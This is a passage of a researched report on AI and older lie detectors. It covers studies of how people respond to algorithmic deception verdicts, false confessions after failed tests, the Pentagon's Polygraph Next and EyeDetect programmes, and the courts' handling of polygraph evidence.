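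The evidence therefore supports the claim that existing classifiers average about 75 percent accuracy on the kinds of data researchers usually collect, and often do worse on unfamiliar material. It does not establish that 75 percent is a ceiling. Loconte and colleagues partly accept this when they say that current research conventions are unlikely to raise the limit. They propose a large shared collection of statements in many languages, and a model trained on all of it.

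To exceed this ceiling, a team would have to finish its model first and then test it on new statements from people and situations absent from its training data. The team would need to be able to check whether each statement was true, and to give honest and dishonest speakers the same task. Loconte and colleagues recommend publishing the plan in advance. The sample would also have to be large enough, because a score of 80 percent on 100 statements is compatible with a true accuracy of 72 percent, while the same score on 400 statements would put the true accuracy at 76 percent or more.

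Such a result would be a scientific advance, but a detector that is 80 percent accurate would still be unsuitable for screening, where liars are rare.

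## What do officials and suspects do when they believe the machine?

A lie detector affects people only when someone acts on its result. However inaccurate the machine is, an officer may accuse a traveller they would otherwise have let through, and an innocent suspect may begin to doubt their own memory.

### More accusations, but not better ones

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software changes this. The researchers first asked 986 online volunteers to write a true statement about their weekend plans, then a false one based on somebody else's plans. Volunteers could earn £2 if a reader believed the false statement. After removing unusable answers, the researchers trained a language model on the remaining 1,536 statements. In testing,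 it classified 67 percent of statements correctly, catching 81 percent of the lies but also flagging 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

Another 2,040 people then each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, but they did not know how often the program was right.

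Readers without the program accused 19 percent of the writers. Readers in a second group could buy the program's verdict for 5 pence. About a third did, and they accused 58 percent of the writers. When the program labelled a statement a lie, 85 percent of these buyers accused the writer.

Some of that increase might be due to the buyers rather than the program, because suspicious people may be more eager to buy a verdict. To check this, von Schenk and colleagues made a third group of readers the same offer, but told those who chose to buy that no verdict was available. These readers accused 28 percent of the writers, so the verdict itself seems to have raised accusations from about 28 to 58 percent.

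A fourth group saw the verdict without asking for it and was much less willing to accept an accusation. Only 40 percent of these readers agreed when the program labelled a statement a lie.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and accusation rates.

| Group | All writers accused | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 19% | 16% | 23% |
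| Verdict for sale (buyers and others) | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 37% | 24% |
| Program alone | 64% | 81% | 47% |

Readers caught more than twice as many liars when everyone saw the verdict, and they accused hardly any more truthful writers. When readers could choose to buy the verdict, they accused more liars and more truthful writers, and as a group did no better than guessing. The difference between these two groups is small enough that it may be partly due to chance.

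Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the program let accusers shift responsibility onto a machine. People who bought its verdicts also seem to have trusted it, since people were more likely to ask for a verdict if they believed that the program detected lies better than they did and that it rarely made false accusations. Their decision to ask did not depend on how guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation.

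A detective who orders a test on a suspect resembles the buyers, while a border guard whose employer puts a score on every screen is more like the fourth group. Detectives may therefore follow a machine's accusation more readily than guards do.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own judgement. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, Milne and May warn of this risk in criminal investigations and say that experts rely more on AI when its output looks confident and well formatted. The warning is timely because in June 2026 the British government opened a centre to speed up the use of AI by all 43 police forces in England and Wales.

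Experiments on lie detection have often found the opposite. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) trained a program on statements about people's plans for the coming week. They then showed its verdicts to volunteers, who could change them.

| Who judged | Correct | Liars caught | Truthful people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |
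| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| People allowed only small changes | 67% | 60% | 26% |

Volunteers who could overrule the program did almost exactly as well as people who had never seen its verdict. They protected truthful people from false accusations mainly by disbelieving the program, so an agency could get the same result without buying such a program. In borderline cases, where the program's verdicts were least certain, the volunteers' changes made them no more accurate.

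In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would accept the verdicts of a more accurate program. Their 373 participants read statements on topics such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict from an imaginary program, which the researchers described as either 54 or 89 percent accurate. Participants trusted the more accurate program more, but still softened its accusations. The program alone had an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the people using it.

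Participants moved further from the program's accusations the more confident those accusations were. This may be partly because they answered on a slider that started in the middle, so someone who ignored the program and barely moved the slider would appear to reject its most confident verdicts most strongly. But the slider's starting position can't explain why participants shifted accusations by 19 points on a 100-point scale and verdicts of "truthful" by only 5, which suggests they were unwilling to accuse people.

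*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) presents this reluctance as a flaw that undermines the software's accuracy. That is fair for a program that is right 89 percent of the time, but nobody has shown that any border system is nearly that accurate. A sceptical guard helps protect honest travellers from a poor system's mistakes.

People can also trust a machine too much, especially if they don't know how accurate it is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave participants transcripts of an old American television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI adviser's guess and could then switch to it. The researchers selected the AI guesses so that different advisers were right 60, 40 or 20 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random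 guessing.

The best AI adviser helped participants whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The worst one made them less accurate than they had been on their own, but only when the researchers hid its accuracy. Participants had expected AI to be more accurate than the worst adviser was, and they relied on it less when they learned its true accuracy.

### Does it help that a human decides?

The developers of AVATAR and iBorderCtrl stressed that a human officer would make the decisions. Judee Burgoon, a researcher at Discern, which promotes the AVATAR kiosk, said such systems only make assessments and "cannot directly measure deceit", according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). Yet Discern's website claimed that scientists had proved its algorithms better at detecting deception than any alternative, which would give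 an officer who believed it little reason to question the score.

Human control works only if the officer can recognise when the machine is wrong. In the game-show experiment, people could discount a bad adviser only once they knew its accuracy, and officers using AVATAR or iBorderCtrl had no accuracy figure for real travellers.

Even a reviewer who can see the evidence may not reliably catch a machine's errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined people who checked matches from four commercial face recognition programs. The number of wrong matches they accepted depended on the program and its security setting. Those reviewers could compare two faces, but an officer reviewing a credibility score usually has no similar evidence to check it against.

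None of these experiments tested officials at work, and researchers do not seem to have published a comparable study of police, border or asylum officers using AI lie detectors. Officials may be less reluctant than volunteers to make accusations, because suspicion is part of their job.

An officer can also act on a score long before any formal decision. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 experiment in which participants questioned suspects, some of whom had committed a mock crime. Questioners who were led to expect guilt asked more incriminating questions and tried harder to get a confession. This made the suspects sound defensive, and people who later listened to the recordings judged them guilty even when they were innocent.

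The experiment didn't involve a lie detector, but a high deception score could easily create the same expectation. The officer would then decide whether to believe the suspect based partly on behaviour that the score had helped to produce. Leaving the decision to a human is therefore a weak safeguard if that person sees the score before the interview ends.

### How a failed test becomes a confession

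In the United States, interrogators commonly begin by saying they are certain the suspect is guilty, interrupting denials, and presenting evidence to make resistance seem hopeless. They then offer sympathy or an excuse, so that confessing seems the easiest way out. A failed lie detector test is useful in the first stage because interrogators can present it as evidence that the suspect's denial is a lie.

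US police can tell suspects they failed a polygraph test even when they didn't, because the Supreme Court allowed police to lie to suspects about evidence in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). Many other countries forbid such lies. The psychologist David Lykken called pressure from a failed polygraph test the "fourth degree", after the "third degree", an American term for beatings and similar methods of interrogation.

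Some innocent people confess to end the questioning, although they know they did nothing. Others come to believe they are guilty. Kassin and colleagues give the example of Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old who found his mother beaten to death in 1973. Police told him that the polygraph was infallible and that he had failed it. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said, and hours later, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He then described a false memory of cutting her throat. A jury convicted him, but he was exonerated soon afterwards.

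Christopher Tapp, from Idaho, took five recorded polygraph tests, and after each one the police gave him false feedback. He confessed to a murder he had not committed and spent 20 years in prison. Police used a voice stress analyser on 14-year-old Michael Crowe, whose sister had been stabbed to death, and he too confessed. Prosecutors dropped the charges after investigators found the girl's blood on a local drifter's clothes.

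These cases show that telling suspects they failed the test can contribute to a false confession, but they don't show how often this happens. Records of wrongful convictions omit many people who confessed but were cleared before trial. The effect of the test is also hard to separate from the effect of hours of isolation and pressure.

### False evidence in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the effect of false evidence. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), the psychologists Kassin and Kiechel asked students to type letters that someone read aloud, and warned them not to press the ALT key because it would crash the computer. After about a minute, the researchers made the computer crash, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first.

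Some students typed 43 letters a minute and others 67. In half of the sessions, a person secretly working with the researchers claimed to have seen the student press the key, and in the rest that person claimed to have seen nothing. The false witness raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48 to 94 percent. Among slow typists without a false witness, 35 percent signed, while all of the fast typists with one did. Some students also came to believe that they pressed the key.

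Cole, Teboul and colleagues (2013), in *False Confessions and the Use of Incriminating Evidence*, objected that anyone might hit a wrong key without noticing, so they accused people of something they could be certain they had not done. Fifty-five students each filled in a questionnaire alone in a room with an already broken lamp on the table. A researcher then accused them of breaking it. In 26 cases, an administrative assistant also claimed to have heard the lamp break while the student was inside. None of the students took the blame.

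This correction suggests that false evidence is most dangerous when people can't be sure of what they did. But the accusation was brief and the sample was small. Although none of the 26 people confessed, the true confession rate could still be about 1 in 10. Three of the five researchers worked for a company that trains interrogators. The company later stopped teaching the main American method of accusatory interrogation, partly because of the risk of false confessions.

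The later evidence mostly supports Kassin and Kiechel. In one experiment, researchers edited a video to show participants stealing money in a gambling game, and all of them confessed. In a 2023 meta-analysis, the odds of a false confession were 2.88 times higher with false evidence than with direct questioning. If 10 percent of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 24 percent would confess when faced with false evidence.

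The students faced a false witness or a doctored video, not a failed lie detector test, so these figures can't be applied directly to polygraphs or AI. A failed test may put less pressure than such evidence on a suspect who distrusts the machine, but more on one who trusts it, because the result seems to reveal guilty knowledge in their own body. That pressure would be especially hard to resist for a suspect who had been drunk, exhausted or in shock and could not fully remember the night in question.

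### Emmanuel Mervilus

Belief in a lie detector can also harm someone who never confesses. In October 2006, a man who had been robbed and stabbed in Elizabeth, New Jersey, pointed out Emmanuel Mervilus and a friend to the police. Mervilus was 22 and supported his mother, who had cancer, and two younger siblings. He insisted that the victim was mistaken and offered to take a polygraph test.

Mervilus had good reason to trust the machine. Earlier that year, police had dropped drug charges against him after he passed a polygraph, Judge Ambro wrote in *Mervilus v. Union County* (2023). This time he agreed in writing that the prosecution could use the result at trial and that he would not call his own polygraph expert. His mother had died a few days before the test, MIT Technology Review reported, and he was distraught when he took it.

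The examiner, John Kaminskas, used a method that the American Polygraph Association did not accredit. It included 24 clues unrelated to the body's reactions, such as how thoroughly someone washed their hands and whether they were a first-born child. Other polygraph methods count the absence of a reaction as a sign of truthfulness, but examiners using this one were taught that at least 85 percent of people who did not react were lying.

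Kaminskas asked Mervilus whether he knew "for sure" who had committed the robbery. Mervilus said yes, because someone had told him. Kaminskas objected that hearsay was not certain knowledge and repeated the question until Mervilus changed his answer to no. This was the only question about the crime on which his reactions suggested deception.

Kaminskas also ran the recordings through a computer program, which reported "probable deception". The program could not correct for how he had obtained the answer. Years later, Charles Honts, the polygraph supporter, examined the recordings as an expert for Mervilus and concluded that they strongly indicated he was truthful. The other side's expert thought they either showed deception or were inconclusive. Under the agreement, the prosecution could not have used an inconclusive result.

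At the trial in 2008, the victim pointed to a different Black man instead of Mervilus. But Kaminskas testified that he had never had a confirmed mistake, and Mervilus could not call an expert to rebut him. The jury found Mervilus guilty, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2011, after he had spent more than three years in prison. At a second trial, prosecutors left out the polygraph, and the jury acquitted him in well under an hour.

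Mervilus sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed his case to continue, ruling that a jury could find that Kaminskas had fabricated evidence by recklessly disregarding whether it was true. The court did not decide whether Kaminskas had done so.

### What an AI score would change

An AI score could add to the pressure on a suspect because it is hard to argue with. After a polygraph test, a suspect can ask which question caused the reaction and offer an explanation. The developers of Silent Talker, the system behind iBorderCtrl's lie detector, told MIT Technology Review that they had no working model of how it detects lies and did not need one. Neither the officer nor the suspect could say what had produced the score.

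Software is also quicker to use. Silent Talker's makers charged about $10 per minute of video, so an officer could score every answer in an interview and challenge the suspect on each one the software flagged. Nemesysco, whose voice analysis Britain had tried on benefit claimants, said police in New York and sheriffs in the Midwest used its software when interviewing suspects.

A score might reduce the pressure in some respects. If the software saved every result automatically, a lawyer could later check whether an officer had lied about a suspect failing the test. But the record would not stop the officer from lying during the interview, which is when suspects confess.

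The police might also leave an innocent person alone because of a low deception score, as they did in Mervilus's drug case after he passed a polygraph. This helps innocent people only if the police trust the result, and police who trust it would also free a guilty suspect who passed. The chance of being cleared may encourage innocent people to take a test that can harm them. Mervilus agreed to the second test because he had passed the first.

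## What does this record predict for AI interrogation and credibility assessment?

Most AI lie detectors are too new to have a long record, so the predictions here are based on five patterns that recur in the longer records of the polygraph, SPOT, voice stress analysis and the border kiosks. For each pattern, the table gives a prediction about AI systems and a result that would count against that prediction.

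| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is lower in real use than in the developers' experiments | A test in real use, with independent knowledge of who lied, matches the developers' figure |
| Agencies screen people with tools that researchers have tested mainly on known events | Agencies use the tool only for known events, or test it properly in screening first |
| When critics question a tool's accuracy, its supporters point to admissions, deterrence or speed | An agency drops an inaccurate tool even though it brings admissions |
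| Agencies do not publish how often the tool is wrong in real use | An agency publishes the sensitivity and false positive rate from its own use |
| Agencies start with people who cannot easily refuse | Agencies start with people who lose nothing by refusing |

These predictions rest on a few programmes, most of them American. Auditors and journalists also pay more attention to failures, so the record may leave out tools that worked.

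### Polygraph Next

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the US government, wants $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next or Polygraph+. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists $6.42 million for 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million a year from 2028 to 2031. The money would pay for "standoff sensing", or measuring the body without attaching anything to it, and for machine-learning software to score the measurements. The agency would use the results to vet staff and to look for insiders who pose a threat. It has not said which technologies it will choose, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

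A 2007 Pentagon directive was broad enough to include such tools. It extended the department's polygraph programme to "credibility assessment", which covered existing and potential techniques for judging truthfulness from the body and behaviour (Federation of American Scientists, *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program*, 2007).

In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for prototypes to automate polygraph testing. The Pentagon had a backlog of security clearances, and examiners were preparing and scoring the tests by hand. According to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*, the unit wanted sensors that work at a distance, software that could replace human scorers, and a display that would give officials the scores in real time. Seeing a high score halfway through an interview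 could bias the interviewer toward expecting guilt.

The unit picked two companies. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. Altec Research built a prototype that tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Universities including Maryland and Columbia were to check whether the prototypes met health care standards and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, according to the Potomac Officers Club.

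The Defense Innovation Unit asked for sensors "validated against current CA [credibility assessment] measures". A camera could pass this test if its heart-rate readings matched the polygraph's. That would show that the camera measures heart rate, but not that heart rate reveals a lie. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), the JASON panel judged in 2008 that none of the remote methods it examined, including thermal imaging and eye tracking, was mature.

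Contactless sensors could also make the false alarms worse, because they make it cheap to test people often. If a test wrongly flags a truthful person with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* tests is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

About 1 truthful person in 250 fails a polygraph with a lenient threshold. If a camera with that error rate tested a loyal employee on each of 250 working days, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would be 63 percent, assuming the errors were independent. They probably would not be, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly. The Pentagon may not be planning anything close to daily testing, but an error rate that looks tolerable for one test every five years could be unworkable for continuous monitoring.

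### What the Pentagon ruled out

In July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to presentation slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised the idea, and Defense News asked the agency to respond.

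On 30 September the agency replied that its "active research and development" on modernising the polygraph involved no generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out vocal analysis, facial expression coding and micro-expression analysis. It said the Pentagon would keep monitoring new scientific capabilities for possible later use.

The agency's reply rules out some of the methods with the worst record, including voice analysis. But it does not address the other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. A text classifier need not be a large language model, and most of those that researchers have tested are simpler programs. The reply also does not rule out machine learning that scores heart rate, breathing or eye movements, which is the core of the budget request. And because the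 reply covers only active research, it does not bind the agency next year.

Congress had not approved the money by the end of November 2026. Neither chamber had finished the annual spending bills, and agencies were running on a temporary measure that was due to expire on 11 December, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November. The most likely next step was another temporary measure, which would keep agencies at their existing funding levels into February or March. The agency already calls its research active, so some work seems to be continuing on earlier funding.

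### How EyeDetect works

EyeDetect has more of a record to check because the Utah company Converus has sold it since 2014. The person sits at a screen and answers true-or-false questions for about 30 minutes while an infrared camera records their eye movements, blinks and pupils. Software then scores their honesty from 0 to 100 (CNN, 2017). The test doesn't need an examiner to ask the questions or read the results.

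Kircher and Raskin (2016), two of the test's inventors, set out the theory and the evidence in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test*. Both had earlier reviewed mock-crime studies of the polygraph, and both disclosed a financial interest in Converus. They assume that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that effort widens the pupils.

In their standard experiment, guilty volunteers steal $20 from a secretary's purse. All the volunteers believe that some people have stolen the money and others an exam paper. Each person responds to 16 statements about the money, such as "I took the $20 from the secretary's purse", 16 about the exam paper and 16 neutral ones. The computer presents the set five times. If a person reacts more strongly to the statements about one theft than the other, the software treats this as a sign of lying about that theft.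 The difference in pupil size averages less than a tenth of a millimetre.

This design avoids one weakness of the comparison question test, because an innocent person is accused of both thefts and has a similar reason to worry about each. The advantage disappears if one accusation is more alarming than the other. A job applicant whose brother died of an overdose may react more to statements about drugs than to statements about theft. Someone lying about both topics might also react equally to both and pass, although the software also compares these reactions with those to the neutral statements, which should reduce this risk.

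Liars read the incriminating statements faster, although the inventors had expected them to read more slowly. Kircher and Raskin now think that guilty people try hard to answer quickly to avoid looking suspicious, and that this gives them away. They have seen the effect in several experiments and cultures, which makes it better supported than the shifting signs of guilt in the AVATAR experiments. But the effect depends on a strategy that liars choose, and a liar who has read about the test could choose another.

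*Looking to Deceive* (Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 people with a method related to EyeDetect, a concealed information test based on where they looked. Deliberate control of the gaze made the test worse at separating people who recognised the details from people who did not. EyeDetect may be less vulnerable because pupils are harder to control than gaze.

### Does its accuracy hold up?

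In the standard mock crimes, EyeDetect's method correctly classified about 86 percent of people in the samples researchers used to build the scoring rule, and about 83 percent of people in other samples. That three-point drop is small, but the drop was much larger when the inventors tested National Security Agency employees about minor security violations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates with the bell-curve model for A.

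| Test | Guilty people caught | Innocent people flagged | A | Innocent people flagged per liar caught, if 1 in 10 is lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mock crimes, validation | 82% | 16% | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| NSA staff, 2012, sample used to build the rule | 73% | 12% | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| NSA staff, 2013, validation | 50% | 19% | 0.73 | 3.5 |

The inventors had explanations for the poor 2013 result. They could not reward employees for passing, and many of the employees were polygraph examiners who knew that failing had almost no consequences. In an earlier experiment, stronger motivation to pass had made some of the measurements more informative. The researchers also had to take the employees' word for who had broken the rules. Only 34 of the 60 people tested were guilty, so the test's true rate of catching liars could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

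These are fair points, but some of the difficulties also arise in real vetting. Agencies ask about minor violations and often have only the employee's own word to check the answer against. The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. In one mock crime, the test was about 90 percent accurate when the statements were about the theft itself, and 69 percent accurate when they were about whether the person had falsified their answers about it.

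Converus points to a study of more than 300 people that found no significant difference between eye behaviour in the laboratory and in the field, according to The Intercept. This is some evidence that the reactions also occur outside the laboratory, but the finding does not measure the software's accuracy. The software could make more mistakes in one setting even if people's eyes behave similarly in both.

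The greater weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from people with a stake in the product. In *Five-Minute Biometrics Primers*, Joseph and Slater looked for accuracy studies by researchers without financial ties to the company and found none. In 2020 a member of Converus's advisory board told MIT Technology Review that he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until others had replicated the results.

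Other laboratories have since studied eye tracking, mostly with the concealed information test. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods. The researchers discarded five polygraph recordings because of poor data but no eye recordings, which is a practical advantage for eye tracking. But the sample was small, and the study used a different kind of test from the one Converus sells.

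The first prediction therefore holds for EyeDetect so far, on the strength of one small study. It can't yet be tested for Polygraph Next.

### From a stolen $20 to a job application

CNN reported that by 2017 organisations in 34 countries were using EyeDetect for job interviews and corporate investigations. According to Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019), FedEx used it in Panama and Uber used it in Mexico to screen out drivers with criminal histories, while the credit agency Experian used it to test its staff in Colombia. The Afghan government was also a customer, and police in Northumbria, in northern England, tried EyeDetect on sex offenders to measure their rehabilitation.

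The company told WIRED that its US customers included the federal government and 21 state and local law enforcement agencies. The State Department paid $25,000 to test people hired locally at the US embassy in Guatemala, according to WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future*. Police forces in at least five states have used the company's lie detector to vet recruits. The Intercept found a Christian counselling service in Texas that used it on couples after an affair.

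Most of this is screening, whereas volunteers in the experiments answered questions about a theft they had or had not committed shortly before. This supports the second prediction.

The polygraph began in police investigations and spread to screening later, but the new tools have taken a different route. EyeDetect's format began as a polygraph technique for checking travellers at ports of entry for drugs and explosives, and the Pentagon intends to use Polygraph Next for vetting from the start. AI systems may therefore reach mass use without first being proven in criminal cases, which would have given some warning.

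Screening is also getting cheaper. Converus has launched VerifEye, a smartphone app that measures a person's eyes while they read statements on the phone unsupervised, according to TechBuzz's *Converus launches VerifEye, a truth verification phone app*. Pupils respond far more to light than to lying, so testing people on their own phones, in whatever room they are in, adds another possible source of error.

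### What supporters offer, and what agencies publish

The third prediction has had mixed results. The psychologists Ewout Meijer and Leonard Saxe, both sceptics, told The Intercept that US agencies keep the polygraph because the threat of a test brings out confessions and deters dishonest applicants. But Converus mostly defends EyeDetect as accurate. Russ Warner, a member of its management team, argued that if bodily changes had no correlation with deception, nobody could use them to tell liars from truthful people. This is true, but a test based on a real correlation across a group can still misclassify many individuals.

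The Pentagon has promised both speed and accuracy. Its 2023 request asked for a system that "exceeds performance achieved by current capabilities". But nobody has established how accurate the polygraph is in screening, so there is no baseline for judging whether a new system is more accurate. If agreement with polygraph scores is used as the baseline, a faster system could meet the target while repeating the polygraph's mistakes.

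The fourth prediction has stronger support. In 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried EyeDetect on staff in specialised training, and Pentagon budget documents described the results as mixed, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. The Pentagon's National Center for Credibility Assessment still commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a new scoring algorithm, Congress added $3 million, and researchers planned a trial with questions relevant to the Texas-Mexico border.

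If the eyes carry a usable signal, building a better algorithm is a reasonable response to mixed results, but it makes testing on new people especially important. A Pentagon spokesperson said the agency expected to give its results to decision makers, which does not commit it to publishing them.

The same centre does research, trains people and oversees the field, according to HigherGov's *Insider Threat*. In 2003 the National Research Council criticised a very similar arrangement at the Defense Department's Polygraph Institute.

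Some researchers and agencies show signs of a healthier attitude. Kircher and Raskin published a result in which their own test caught only half of the guilty people. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, held a contest to find better ways of judging credibility tools. An official told Federal News Network, "We need these protocols to evaluate how good these technologies are."

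Polygraph Next gives the Pentagon a chance to prove the fourth prediction wrong. The 2023 plan had three stages: a benchmark of the scoring and sensors, validation in a laboratory, and approval to run on Defense Department networks. A successful prototype could then lead straight to a production contract without further competition. The plan would be much stronger if, after the laboratory stage and before any production contract, outsiders measured the system's errors on real vetting cases and published the results.

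### Who is tested first?

People with little power appear early in these programmes, including sex offenders in Northumbria, drivers in Mexico and local hires at an embassy. Joseph and Slater reported that Converus also lobbied the US government to use EyeDetect on refugees, although it was unclear whether anyone had used it that way. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants, which may help explain why so many of the early corporate customers were in Latin America.

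But there are clear exceptions. Polygraph Next is meant for staff and applicants with access to secrets, and the leak tests of 2026 reached some of the most senior officers in the armed forces. The first real travellers to face AVATAR were applying for a faster border lane. Like refugees and parolees, these people all want something that someone else controls, so the prediction works better as a claim about dependence than about poverty or low status. The groups still differ in what happens after a mistake, because an admiral has allies, while a refugee may be deported before anyone looks at the error.

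### Asylum claims, police questioning and AI interviewers

There is less evidence for lie detection in asylum decisions than the public debate might suggest. Developers and critics have discussed testing asylum seekers with border kiosks, but the published trials used volunteers and ordinary travellers. Dialect recognition is a better-documented use of AI in asylum cases. Since 2017 Germany's asylum office has used software that estimates an applicant's dialect from their speech, so that officials can compare it with the country the person says they come from. The software does not detect signs of lying, but an official may still treat a mismatch as evidence of a lie, even though people who grew up in exile or near a border can honestly speak a dialect that doesn't match.

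The most serious report of emotion recognition in police questioning comes from China. In 2021 an anonymous software engineer told the BBC that he had installed cameras meant to read people's emotions in police stations in Xinjiang, and that the authorities had tested them on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He compared the system to a lie detector. His account does not show how widely police used the cameras or whether anyone was punished because of them. If it is accurate, it is the clearest support for the fifth prediction, because detainees in Xinjiang are among the people least able to refuse a test.

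The well-documented AI interviewers follow a script. AVATAR and iBorderCtrl's virtual policeman asked fixed questions, and so does EyeDetect. A language model could ask useful follow-up questions based on a person's answers, which these systems can't do. That may make AI interviewers both more valuable and more dangerous than the scripted systems.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned them about it, including some misleading questions. Participants questioned by a language-model chatbot formed about three times as many false memories as those who were asked no misleading questions. The experiment shows that an AI interviewer can damage the evidence it is supposed to collect, but not that an ordinary chatbot would, because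 the researchers had set this one up to reinforce wrong answers.

### Where the comparison with the polygraph fails

The five predictions apply to machines that infer lying from a person's body, voice or manner, but much less well to software that compares what someone says with independent facts.

The Pentagon already does this on a large scale. Its vetting agency used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years. Now it continuously runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. If the police arrest an employee on a Friday, an analyst sees it on Monday. According to Biometric Update, an official told reporters in 2024 that the agency was finding potentially damaging information seven years and one month earlier than before for people with a secret clearance, and two years and seven months earlier for those with a top secret one.

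Screening for arrests also produces false alarms, but they make up a far smaller share of the results. As an invented example, suppose that police arrest 50 of 10,000 employees in a year. The system finds 45 of the arrests and wrongly links 1 in 1,000 of the other employees to somebody else's record. It would produce about 10 false alarms and 45 correct ones. Analysts could clear up most of the false alarms with a phone call to check whether the name and date of birth match. Employees can also dispute an arrest record, which they can't do with a measurement of their pupils.

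However, the official figures measure speed, not how many alerts were correct or important. Record checks also miss anything that leaves no record, so a careful spy with no debts or arrests would pass.

Better questions can make evidence more useful. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006), 82 police trainees each questioned one person about a mock theft. Half had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given an account. Guilty suspects who did not know what the police had found tended to deny things the evidence could prove, while innocent ones had less reason to. The trainees who had learned this technique judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others.

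This improvement is much larger than any that researchers have reliably obtained from cameras or voice analysis, but it comes from one laboratory experiment in which the interviewers had real evidence to work with. Software could plausibly help by searching thousands of messages and travel records for conflicts with a statement and suggesting what to ask. We don't yet know how well it would work in a real case.

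Such software would go wrong in its own ways. Honest people misremember dates and contradict themselves, especially when they describe traumatic events or speak through an interpreter. A language model can misread a translation and report a contradiction that isn't there. Records can be wrong, and many refugees come from places where the records are missing or belong to the government they fled. A system that treats unconfirmed claims as a sign of lying would penalise these refugees. The software would also give officials a reason to demand everyone's messages and location history, which is far more intrusive than a polygraph's blood pressure cuff.

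Agencies may also mix the two approaches. Biometric Update reported that the Pentagon had moved most of the budget line that funded its eye-movement research to a platform that combines vetting alerts with other data about staff. Officials also plan to add biometric data to the automated checks, though this could mean only fingerprints. If a future system merged arrest records and eye-movement scores into one risk rating, an official who saw a high rating would not know whether it came from a court file or from a pupil that widened by a tenth of a millimetre.

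## Which safeguards survived, and whom do they protect?

Whether someone could challenge such a rating would depend largely on who they were. Over the past century, courts and legislatures have made several kinds of rules against lie detectors, most of which have lasted. They protect defendants and private employees far better than they protect travellers, asylum seekers or applicants for security clearances.

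### Keeping results out of court

The oldest safeguard dates from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, who was on trial for murder, wanted the jury to hear from an expert who had tested him with an early lie detector based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that scientific evidence had to be generally accepted by experts in its field, and that this test was not. American courts used the same reasoning to exclude polygraph results until the 1990s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Scheffer* (1998).

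In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this standard in federal courts. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a judge can admit expert evidence that is relevant and reliable, even if experts do not generally accept it. Some federal appeals courts then stopped excluding polygraph results automatically, while another reaffirmed its ban. In 1998 most states still excluded the results completely. New Mexico was the only state that generally admitted them without requiring both sides to agree in advance.

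The *Scheffer* case was about an airman, Edward Scheffer, who worked as an informant on drug investigations. In April 1992 he gave the Air Force a urine sample and took a polygraph test before the result came back. The examiner saw no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court martial, Scheffer said he must have taken the drug without knowing it. He wanted to mention the polygraph result, but a 1991 military rule forbade this.

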